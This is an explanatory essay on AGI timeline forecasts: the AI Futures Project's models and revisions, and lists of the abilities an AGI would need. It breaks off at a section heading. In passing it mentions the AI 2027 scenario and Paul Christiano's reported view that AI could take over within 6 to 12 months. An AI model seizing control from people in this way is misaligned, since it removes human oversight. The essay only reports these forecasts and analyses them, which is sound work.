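Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked about the bottlenecks for coding agents (AI systems that write and test software by themselves), Karpathy replied, "Actually making it work." FutureSearch (2025) quotes the exchange. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that contributed to the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, and it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

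Karpathy's view matched a wider shift in opinion. Wiblin (2026) recalls that short forecasts spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that opinion moved back toward longer ones in the second half of the year. But the obstacle Karpathy had named soon shrank. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically started working only in December 2025. He didn't give a new date for AGI, and he had also listed other weaknesses, so his forecast may not have changed much.

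### What the AI Futures Project forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the definitions and calculations behind its forecasts, along with each revision. People who give dates in interviews rarely explain how they arrived at them.

The group became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. By the time it was published, Kokotajlo's median estimate had moved to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The group kept the scenario in 2027 partly because they still considered it the single most likely year.

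In December 2025 the group replaced its original calculations with a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out these milestones, among others:

- An Automated Coder can do all of an AI company's coding. The company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher can do all of the company's AI research, including deciding what to study. The company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the best human researchers without AI.
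- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.

The first version of the model started from an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that this horizon was growing roughly exponentially for coding tasks. The group guessed how long the horizon would have to be for an Automated Coder and extended the trend to that point. It then allowed for the possibility that computing power would grow more slowly, that AI would speed up AI research, and that the horizon would grow faster than exponentially, since a system that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

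Between the Automated Coder and the superhuman researcher, "research taste" matters most. This is skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Once coding is automated, a company can set up experiments faster, but it still has a limited number of chips to run them on. With better taste, it learns more from each experiment. If taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate without extra chips.

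The group runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which produces a range of dates. Some of the values are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters then adjust the result by hand. In December 2025 the model gave Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved the median to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes or companies might run short of training data. He also gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

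By August 2026 the group preferred a simpler starting point, because nobody could tell what time horizon an Automated Coder needed. It now relied most on "coding uplift", the number of times faster that software engineers work with AI than without. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20, and expected the uplift minus 1 to double every five months. The wait is then

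$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months},$$

which points to about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of around 3.5 months, which would cut the wait to 15 months. But people often overestimate how much a tool speeds them up, and nobody has measured the uplift precisely.

### How Kokotajlo's forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI back to 2018 and 2021. Kokotajlo's fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 at the end of 2022. The later changes are smaller, but they concern several milestones:

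| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February to April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | May to November 2027, across all the forecasters |

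The last column gives dates for two different milestones. The January 2026 forecast of December 2030 is for AGI, while the April forecast of mid-2028 is for the Automated Coder, a machine that only has to do the coding. The date for the Automated Coder moved by about a year and a half, not the two and a half years between those two entries.

In February 2025 Kokotajlo gave a later date, largely because Lifland and a colleague had persuaded him that there was a large gap between topping the tests and doing real coding work. By November he thought AI was advancing somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The December model then put the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. Most of this shift came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, rather than from disappointing AI systems.

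The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecasts earlier, reversing part of the previous delay. In addition to Kokotajlo's change, Lifland moved his median forecast for an Automated Coder from 2032 to mid-2030.

Lifland is unusually open about his reasons. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2060, partly because he thought that people who choose to work on AI tend to expect AGI early. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022 after badly underestimating AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In mid-2024 he moved it from 2038 to 2035, at least partly, he recalls, because he was spending time around people with earlier dates. Other forecasters are probably influenced by their friends too, but few of them record it. Lifland's median was 2031 by April 2025 and back at 2035 by January 2026.

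### A delay that newspapers exaggerated

In January 2026 several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for superhuman AI. He had, but the newspapers wrongly compared the scenario's date of 2027, which was a mode (the single most likely year), with the new model's output, which was closer to a median.

As Legg's forecast shows, when a forecast is skewed toward later dates, its mode can be well before its median. Comparing a forecaster's old mode with their new median can therefore make it look as if they changed their mind when their forecast stayed the same.

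The papers also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but by default the site showed later dates based on Lifland's assumptions. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's new median of January 2035 would have given a delay of more than seven years. Some articles also wrongly implied that the group had once been confident of 2027.

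The AI Futures Project admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The scenario's title, *AI 2027*, was also bound to make people think its authors expected AGI that year.

### The revisions of November 2026

In November 2026 the forecasts moved sharply earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (If the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, $2^{0.8}\approx1.7$.)

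Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group had delayed its forecast in December 2025 mainly because it had become more cautious about this speed-up, and the new evidence undermined that reason.

The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Result |
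|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report from using AI | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down much.

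The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. Several depend on Anthropic's own figures or on METR's estimate, which is very uncertain. If the true pace were 1.3 times the historical one and AI's share stayed at 80%, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 instead of 1.7. At three times the historical pace, it would be 2.4. The group published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought them very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

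In 2023, Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around the Sun that would capture its energy. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. This newer view gives no probability, so it can't be converted into a new median.

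Patel wrote in June 2025 that he expected AI to learn on the job as well as a person does by about 2032. He saw its inability to do so as the main obstacle. He now expects superintelligence, which is probably a harder milestone, by 2030.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if there were still nothing close to one at the end of 2028. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small difference in how fast it accelerates can move the date a lot. He also asks why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress for months. If they could have drawn the same conclusion earlier, part of November's shift came from forecasters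 catching up with what was already known, rather than from faster progress in AI.

That autumn, before the new revisions, Legg and Hassabis both expected AGI in 2028 or later. Their statements are also more cautious than the AI Futures Project's.

### What 1,386 employees signed

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei, Legg, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs his own company.

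The statement has no date or probability for AGI. Its closest claim is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Some signatories went further in personal comments. Shengjia Zhao of Meta thought the leading laboratories were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, called the recent pace of progress "a shock".

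So many signatures from rival companies show that the worry extends well beyond a few executives, but not what the typical employee expects. These companies have many thousands of employees, and those who think automated research is far off had little reason to sign. Someone who saw only a 10% chance of it within five years could also have signed in good conscience, because the statement argues for being prepared.

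### Who gains from an early date?

A company head who predicts an early date attracts attention, investors and staff, and can make current losses look worthwhile given the huge reward to come. Huang's company sells the chips that AI developers need, so he gains if they believe that more computing power has already produced AGI.

But company heads also see unreleased systems and know how much of their own research AI is doing. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts so much because outsiders had rarely been able to check companies' claims about their own progress. Todd finds that company heads were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, which suggests that their inside knowledge helped them forecast.

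People outside the big companies have motives too. LeCun left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to language models, and it will find investors more easily if they think language models can't reach human level. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a slowdown, and an early date makes a slowdown more urgent. Even Legg was talking about a competitor's product when he denied that AGI had arrived.

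Statements that go against a person's interests therefore deserve extra weight. Hinton left Google partly so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Kokotajlo moved his date later several times in the year after publishing a famous scenario about 2027, although this made him look less prescient. The employees' statement only partly goes against its signatories' interests. A real slowdown could cost their companies money, but asking the government to develop the means for one requires little of them, and the warning also advertises how powerful their products may become.

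Forecasters with a stake in the answer may still be right about the date. Their motives matter most when they give no reasons that others can check. Readers of Altman's "few thousand days" forecast have to trust his judgement, but anyone who doubts the AI Futures Project's motives can change its assumptions on the website and see what date results.

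## Lists of the abilities a general intelligence would need

Forecasters usually define AGI by what it can accomplish, such as doing most jobs. Other researchers have tried to list the abilities a machine would need to do this. A good list would make forecasts easier to check, because people could see which abilities machines still lack.

### A map without a route

In late 2008 and early 2009, John Laird and Pat Langley organised two workshops on how to evaluate human-level AI. An AGI Roadmap Workshop followed at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) presents the results of these discussions. Ben Goertzel, who had helped run a 2009 survey of AGI researchers, was one of its twelve authors.

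The group began without an agreed goal or starting point. They adopted Nilsson's goal of a machine that people can teach to do ordinary paid jobs, and they modeled the path to it on a child's development from birth to adulthood. One side of their map shows the psychologist Jean Piaget's four stages, which run from moving and sensing in infancy to reasoning about hypothetical events in adolescence. The other side draws on Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children learn from other people and from tools such as books and calculators.

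The group also listed 14 areas of competence: perception, memory, attention, reasoning, planning, learning, quantitative skills, communication, social interaction, emotion, motivation, modelling oneself and others, physical action, and building or creating things. Adams and colleagues call the list intuitive and say that cognitive science couldn't yet supply a complete one. They wanted it to be broad so that researchers wouldn't test only the abilities that suited their own test environment.

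To test these abilities, they proposed scenarios that combine a setting with tasks:

- **Video games.** The machine learns many different games, including some its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and the controller.
- **Preschool.** A robot or a simulated child plays with blocks and balls and talks with people. In one task, Ben moves a ball to another box while Sam is out of the room, and the machine has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.
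- **Reading.** The machine works through the school reading curriculum and takes the children's tests. It starts with picture books, where much of the story is only in the pictures.
- **Stories and scenes.** It watches a film and retells it in words, or turns a written story into a film.
- **School.** It joins a real high school class through a virtual classroom on a big screen. Hidden staff may do the seeing and hearing for it, so that researchers can study its learning before they have solved perception.
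- **Coffee.** A robot arrives at a strange house, explains itself, finds the kitchen and makes coffee the way the householder likes it. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces the coffee test to a 2007 interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that nobody would ever build a robot that could pass it. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They also thought the test was very hard to cheat on, because kitchens vary so much that the easiest way to pass would be to build a robot that can learn any household chore.

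The paper refers to seven scenarios but describes only these six. The seventh is presumably Nilsson's employment test, at the far corner of the map.

The authors set no order for developing the abilities. Researchers in robotics and deep learning often wanted to start with perception and movement, while those who worked with logic preferred to start with language and inference. Any order would have favoured one camp, and the authors wanted the camps to compare results on the same tasks. The decision was wise, because language models didn't develop in the order children do. Children see and hear long before they can read, but when other researchers later scored GPT-4, it did fairly well at reading and writing and scored zero for sight and hearing.

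The paper gives no dates either. Its authors don't explain why, but they had little to base a timetable on, because there was no agreed route to general intelligence and no precise measure of progress. As a rough guide, they suggest that a system that did well in half of the areas, in several scenarios, would be very substantial progress, and that one that did well in 90% of them would have almost reached general intelligence.

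### Teaching a machine with apples

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) lists just two fundamental abilities, communication and learning. The three researchers, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, proposed a machine without senses or a body that would receive one stream of bits and send out another. They reasoned that people have written down much of what they know, and that language can stand in for the senses, for instance if a separate program supplies a description of the objects in front of the machine.

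The machine, called the Learner, would start in a simulated world that works like an old text adventure game. A simple program called the Teacher sets tasks and gives a reward of 1 or −1. Another program, the Environment, carries out the Learner's commands and reports what happened. The lessons build on each other:

1. The Learner repeats characters, then words, then whole commands.
2. It gets a reward only if a command has the intended effect. "Move" fails if there is a barrier in the way.
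3. It learns categories, for example that turning left and turning right are both turning.
4. It breaks orders into steps. "Find an apple" means moving and looking again and again until an apple appears.
5. It learns to ask for directions, which is much faster than searching at random.

Mikolov and colleagues wanted to score Learners by how many new tasks they mastered in a fixed time, counting from the first attempt. A machine that only memorised answers would fall further behind as the tasks became more complicated.

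They considered long-term memory the key component. It had to store skills as well as facts, so a machine that had learned to search, carry and count could fetch one apple and two bananas without further training. They thought the methods of 2015 couldn't do this. Users would motivate the machine by controlling its rewards. A mature Learner might no longer need explicit rewards because it would have learned habits such as curiosity.

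The roadmap describes the teaching environment in much more detail than the Learner. Its authors admit that they had no concrete design for the Learner, and *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) also criticises the roadmap for lacking concrete suggestions for other critical parts of the machine. The roadmap's only timetable is a remark that it would take "years, if not decades" for basic intelligent machines to become competitive with humans.

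Mikolov and colleagues expected the Learner to master its small world before reading the Internet. Developers of today's language models reverse that order. They first train a model on a huge amount of text, which makes it fluent without practice in a small world, and then use rewards to shape its behaviour.

### An institute for comparing roadmaps

Marek Rosa, who runs the AI company GoodAI in Prague, founded the AI Roadmap Institute with his team to compare plans like these. In a 2016 talk, Rosa said the institute would collect roadmaps, identify the skills, open problems and proposed solutions in each, and combine them in one visual summary. This summary could show that two groups were working on the same problem under different names, or that nobody was working on a problem. According to GoodAI's *AI Roadmap Institute*, the collection would cover both plans for building general AI and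 plans for keeping humanity safe from it.

Rosa and Feyereisl made a short sample comparison of GoodAI's own "School for AI" and CommAI-env, the software environment that grew out of the Mikolov roadmap. Both projects teach a machine skills gradually, but they differ on the order. GoodAI's 2017 roadmap was an ordered list, and the company explains in AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* that each skill depends on all the preceding ones. Mikolov and colleagues grouped tasks into levels and let the machine find its own way through each one.

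GoodAI also hoped to assign the skills to different research groups as separate problems. This doesn't fit well with a strict order, because a group working on the tenth skill would have to wait for the first nine.

The institute doesn't seem to have decided which route was best. GoodAI's *Proposals* lists three of the institute's publications, two of which are about keeping competition between AI developers from becoming dangerous. GoodAI later moved away from its own ordered list and organised its 2021–22 roadmap around four research areas, including learning to learn and lifelong learning.

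### Google DeepMind's grid

Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a scale that works for any route. They rate AI systems on performance, meaning how well a system does compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do. The performance levels are:

| Level | Compared with people |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – |
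| 1: Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| 3: Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults |
| 4: Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Each level has a "narrow" and a "general" version. The Go program AlphaGo counts as a narrow Virtuoso. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that by this standard the general systems of around 2024 had only reached "Emerging". The levels resemble the standard ones for self-driving cars, and they let people discuss progress towards AGI without agreeing on a single threshold for it.

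*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a framework in which a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, to count as general. In this framework, a body makes a system more general but isn't required.

In Morris and colleagues' grid, a general system has to reach the standard on most tasks, but they don't list the tasks, so the same system could count as an Expert AGI or fall far short, depending on who chooses them. Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" has the same weakness.

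Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the grid has nothing between narrow and general, and propose five degrees of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) fills this gap with a middle column, "Broad".

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the abilities an AGI would need. It uses a well-educated adult as the standard for AGI and scores AI systems against that standard from 0% to 100%.

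They took their abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups test questions by whether the same people tend to do well on them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives a version with 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of these, including smell, touch and physical coordination. They also split long-term memory into storage and retrieval and merged two kinds of speed, so they ended up with ten abilities. Each is worth ten points:

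| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Sight | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The points for each ability are divided among narrower tests. Mathematics has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Memory storage has four points for linking new pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of events and stories, and three for exact recall. A tester might ask the machine what it discussed with somebody yesterday, or what was on the shopping list. Neither model earned any of the ten points for memory storage.

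A model that scores zero on memory storage can't score more than 90% overall, however good it is at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a model to a person with amnesia.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of those points, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory contributed nothing. The models came out 29 months apart, so a straight line through their totals would reach 100% in early 2029, but a line through their scores for memory storage would stay at zero. The total can therefore suggest steady progress towards AGI even if one of the requirements hasn't improved at all.

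Weighting the abilities equally also affects the overall score. If storage and retrieval counted as one ability, as in the 16-ability version of the theory, GPT-5's overall score would rise from 57% to 61%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend publishing the separate scores along with the overall score.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. More than a year later, their project page still has scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can carry out the tests by hand, so outsiders can update the scores, but two graders may disagree.

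### Google DeepMind's newer list has no total

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, made a new list for Google DeepMind. Legg and Morris are among the authors. It has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation (producing text, speech or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing what one knows and noticing one's mistakes)
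- executive functions, such as planning and resisting habits

Problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others, bring the total to ten.

Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education. A system's result for each faculty would be the percentage of people it beats. These results would form a profile of strengths and weaknesses, with no overall score. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems because good tests are still lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

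One possible milestone is a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. This is a much higher standard than matching at least half of the people in the sample, which is how Burnell and colleagues describe it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would meet the standard (assuming normally distributed scores).

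### What the lists have in common

The table compares the five lists.

| | Adams and colleagues | Mikolov and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | All five senses, plus body position | Text first, images later if needed | Not specified | Sight and hearing, 20 points | Mainly sight, hearing and text |
| Memory | Yes | The key component | Not specified | 30 points | Yes |
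| Learning | Yes | One of the two core abilities | Must learn new skills | Mostly under memory storage | Yes, six kinds |
| Reasoning | Yes | By combining learned skills | Not specified | 10 points, including planning | Yes |
| Social understanding | Several areas, including emotion | Conversation | Not specified | 2 points, plus parts of other tests | Yes |
| Physical action | Yes | Only in a simulated world | Not required | Left out | Motor control, under generation |
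| Motivation | Yes, even altruism | Rewards from users | Not required; autonomy has its own scale | Left out | Setting and keeping goals |

Physical ability became much less important. In 2012 one of the main tests put a robot in a stranger's kitchen, but under Hendrycks and colleagues' scoring a machine could get 100% without being able to lift a cup. They left out physical skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) instead gives sensory and motor ability half of its score for generality, so a machine that reasons perfectly but can't sense or move would get only 50%. No experiment can show which weight is correct, because the weight depends on what one wants "general" to mean.

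Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. This is close to what the AI Impacts surveys call HLMI. A score of 100% would therefore not mean that HLMI had arrived, and a forecaster could consistently expect the two to come many years apart.

Motives have mostly disappeared from the lists too. Burnell and colleagues recall that the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence* required "autonomous self-control", and the 2012 list included altruism and the ability to delay a reward. Their own framework counts setting a goal and sticking to it as abilities, but they would measure a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, separately. This division is sensible because a more cautious machine isn't necessarily more intelligent.

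A machine that takes over somebody's job has to notice what needs doing without being told each time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines several definitions of AGI, points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether performing when prompted is enough. An assistant that answers every question correctly but never starts anything on its own might count as AGI under one reading and not the other.

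Memory, learning and reasoning appear in every list that names specific abilities. The overlap is most striking for long-term memory. Mikolov and colleagues wrote in 2015 that existing methods couldn't store skills and build on them, and ten years later another group gave GPT-5 no points for storing new information. The two groups started from very different ideas about intelligence, which makes their agreement about this gap somewhat more convincing.

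### Does a machine need the human set?

All five lists use people as their model or yardstick. This is natural because people are the only known example of general intelligence and jobs are designed for them. Burnell and colleagues expect a machine with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some tasks that most people can do. They call this a hypothesis and say researchers still need to find out how each faculty affects performance in real work.

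A list that correctly describes which human abilities depend on each other can be wrong about machines. A person who couldn't form lasting memories would never learn calculus, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage, because it had learned mathematics during training, before anyone used it.

The theory behind the 2025 definition might also miss abilities that people take for granted and machines lack, because it relies on factor analysis, which finds how people differ. An ability that every adult had to almost the same degree would hardly show up in the data, even if nobody could get through a day without it. The 2012 group's method of imagining a robot in a kitchen was less rigorous, but it could identify such abilities, for example realising that one has knocked on the wrong door.

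Lists based on human abilities also leave out abilities that people don't have. Burnell and colleagues give the examples of sensing with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and generating images directly. They accept that some human abilities may be irrelevant for machines.

Researchers also disagree about whether a machine may use substitutes for weak or missing abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues complain of "capability contortions", in which a strength covers up a weakness. For example, developers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long text to work from, or for its unreliable recall of facts by letting it search the web. Mikolov and colleagues saw web search as an advantage, because a machine that could look up the density of gold wouldn't need a large store of facts. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its tools, but they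 admit that a history test with web access measures searching rather than memory.

Whether an ability is real or a workaround shouldn't matter for predicting what machines can do, as long as the workaround keeps working. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that using long texts in place of memory takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Researchers can test whether it fails by giving machines such tasks. If a machine with a good filing system remembers its clients as well as a human lawyer does, its score of zero for memory storage is little help in predicting whether it can do the lawyer's job.

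### What an average hides

If a missing ability does matter, an average can hide it. Under the rough guide in the 2012 paper, a machine that did well in 13 of the 14 areas would be at 93%, or "almost there", even if the missing area was memory.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that averaging lets a machine make up for a complete failure in one area with excellence in another. He uses a family of averages instead. If $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores for $n$ abilities, the average of order $p$ is

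$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

For $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. At $p=0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, for which one multiplies the $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. Fourati calculates the result for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of them all. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the current version of the definition.)

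Improving the weakest ability raises the geometric mean the most. Fourati considers a hypothetical rise in GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would jump from zero to about 54%.

But his measure can be too harsh. A machine with perfect scores in nine abilities and a zero in the tenth gets about 38%, the same as a machine that scores 38% in everything. Few people would consider them equally capable, because the first could do a lot of valuable work that doesn't require the missing ability, while the second would be mediocre at everything.

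The results also depend on what Fourati substitutes for zeros. To avoid calculating with them, he uses one part in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 15%. Using 1% instead would give about 39%. Nobody can measure a machine's memory precisely enough to choose between these two substitutes.

Two versions of GPT-5 got about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles. Fourati says this supports his measure, because its 24% for GPT-5 is closer to those results than 58% is. This is weak evidence, since a percentage on one puzzle test has no fixed relation to a percentage across ten abilities, and easier puzzles would have produced a different match.

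Another option is to give each ability its own pass mark. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels that require a system to reach a threshold in every family of abilities, judged by its worst result in each family. A high score in one ability then can't make up for a low score in another, and the abilities don't need to be weighted. Evaluators still have to set the pass marks, which depend on what the system is for. A machine that answers single questions may need no lasting memory, but one that replaces an office worker for a year probably needs a lot.

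## What researchers think current methods lack

AAAI (2025) asked its members and other researchers whether today's methods can produce the abilities a general intelligence needs, as part of a study of 17 research topics. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, chose 24 experienced researchers, who worked on the study from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The accompanying survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students, and just over half were in North America.

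The best-known question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The 76% figure may not describe all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (AI with a body, such as a robot). If the AGI questions were also optional, the 76% covers only people who chose to answer them.

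According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% of the same researchers gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. But 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder, and 82% wanted public control of any AGI that a private company develops.

AAAI also asked how much of a system would need to be symbolic AI, meaning programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, as in McCarthy's logic, to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said three-quarters or more. Only 55% of respondents chose this topic, so the 61.8% amounts to about 160 people, or a third of everyone surveyed. 79% of them said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, so they knew the subject well but may have favoured their own methods.

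Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, wants researchers to build hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, Voss reports. Mathematicians already use such combinations, with a language model writing a proof and a separate program checking it. His advice has therefore held up better than the title of his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. It's hard to picture what "50% symbolic" would mean for such a system, because the checker does a small part of the work but determines whether the proof is accepted.

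### What counts as a current approach?

The phrase "current AI approaches" is vague, and news reports replaced it with quite different things:

- Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* has the researchers doubting large language models.
- TechSpot has them doubting that more computing power and data will be enough for current models.
- A May 2025 news story, which Slashdot reposted, has them doubting the methods behind today's technology.
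- IBM's *Beyond big models* has them doubting deep learning on its own.

If a language model reached AGI with the help of reinforcement learning (practising solving problems for rewards), web search and notes on its work, the researchers would have been wrong according to IBM's version. They could still be right according to TechSpot's, because the model would have needed more than extra computing power and data. The respondents had little reason to think about this difference. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, during the study, and the panel mentioned such models as research addressing the weaknesses of language models.

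The meaning of "AGI" has also shifted since it was a term for technical papers, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The survey is therefore decent evidence that most AI researchers who answered in early 2025 didn't expect larger versions of the same models to become AGI, but much weaker evidence of what they would think of the systems of late 2026.

Some well-known objections to scaling aren't predictions about what machines will be able to do. Stuart Russell, one of the panellists, complained that companies had invested vast sums in scaling without making a comparable effort to understand the results. That can be true whether or not scaling works. Rossi told IBM that models need to "truly understand, not just predict", and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues, in Voss's account, that human intelligence is inseparable from emotion, selfhood and desire.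 When AI Impacts collected published criticisms of AI methods, it left out claims that a machine might perform as well as people but lack some inner quality. This is the right approach for forecasting, because such a machine would change the world anyway.

The claims below are about performance, so evidence can count for or against them.

### Causes and intuitive physics

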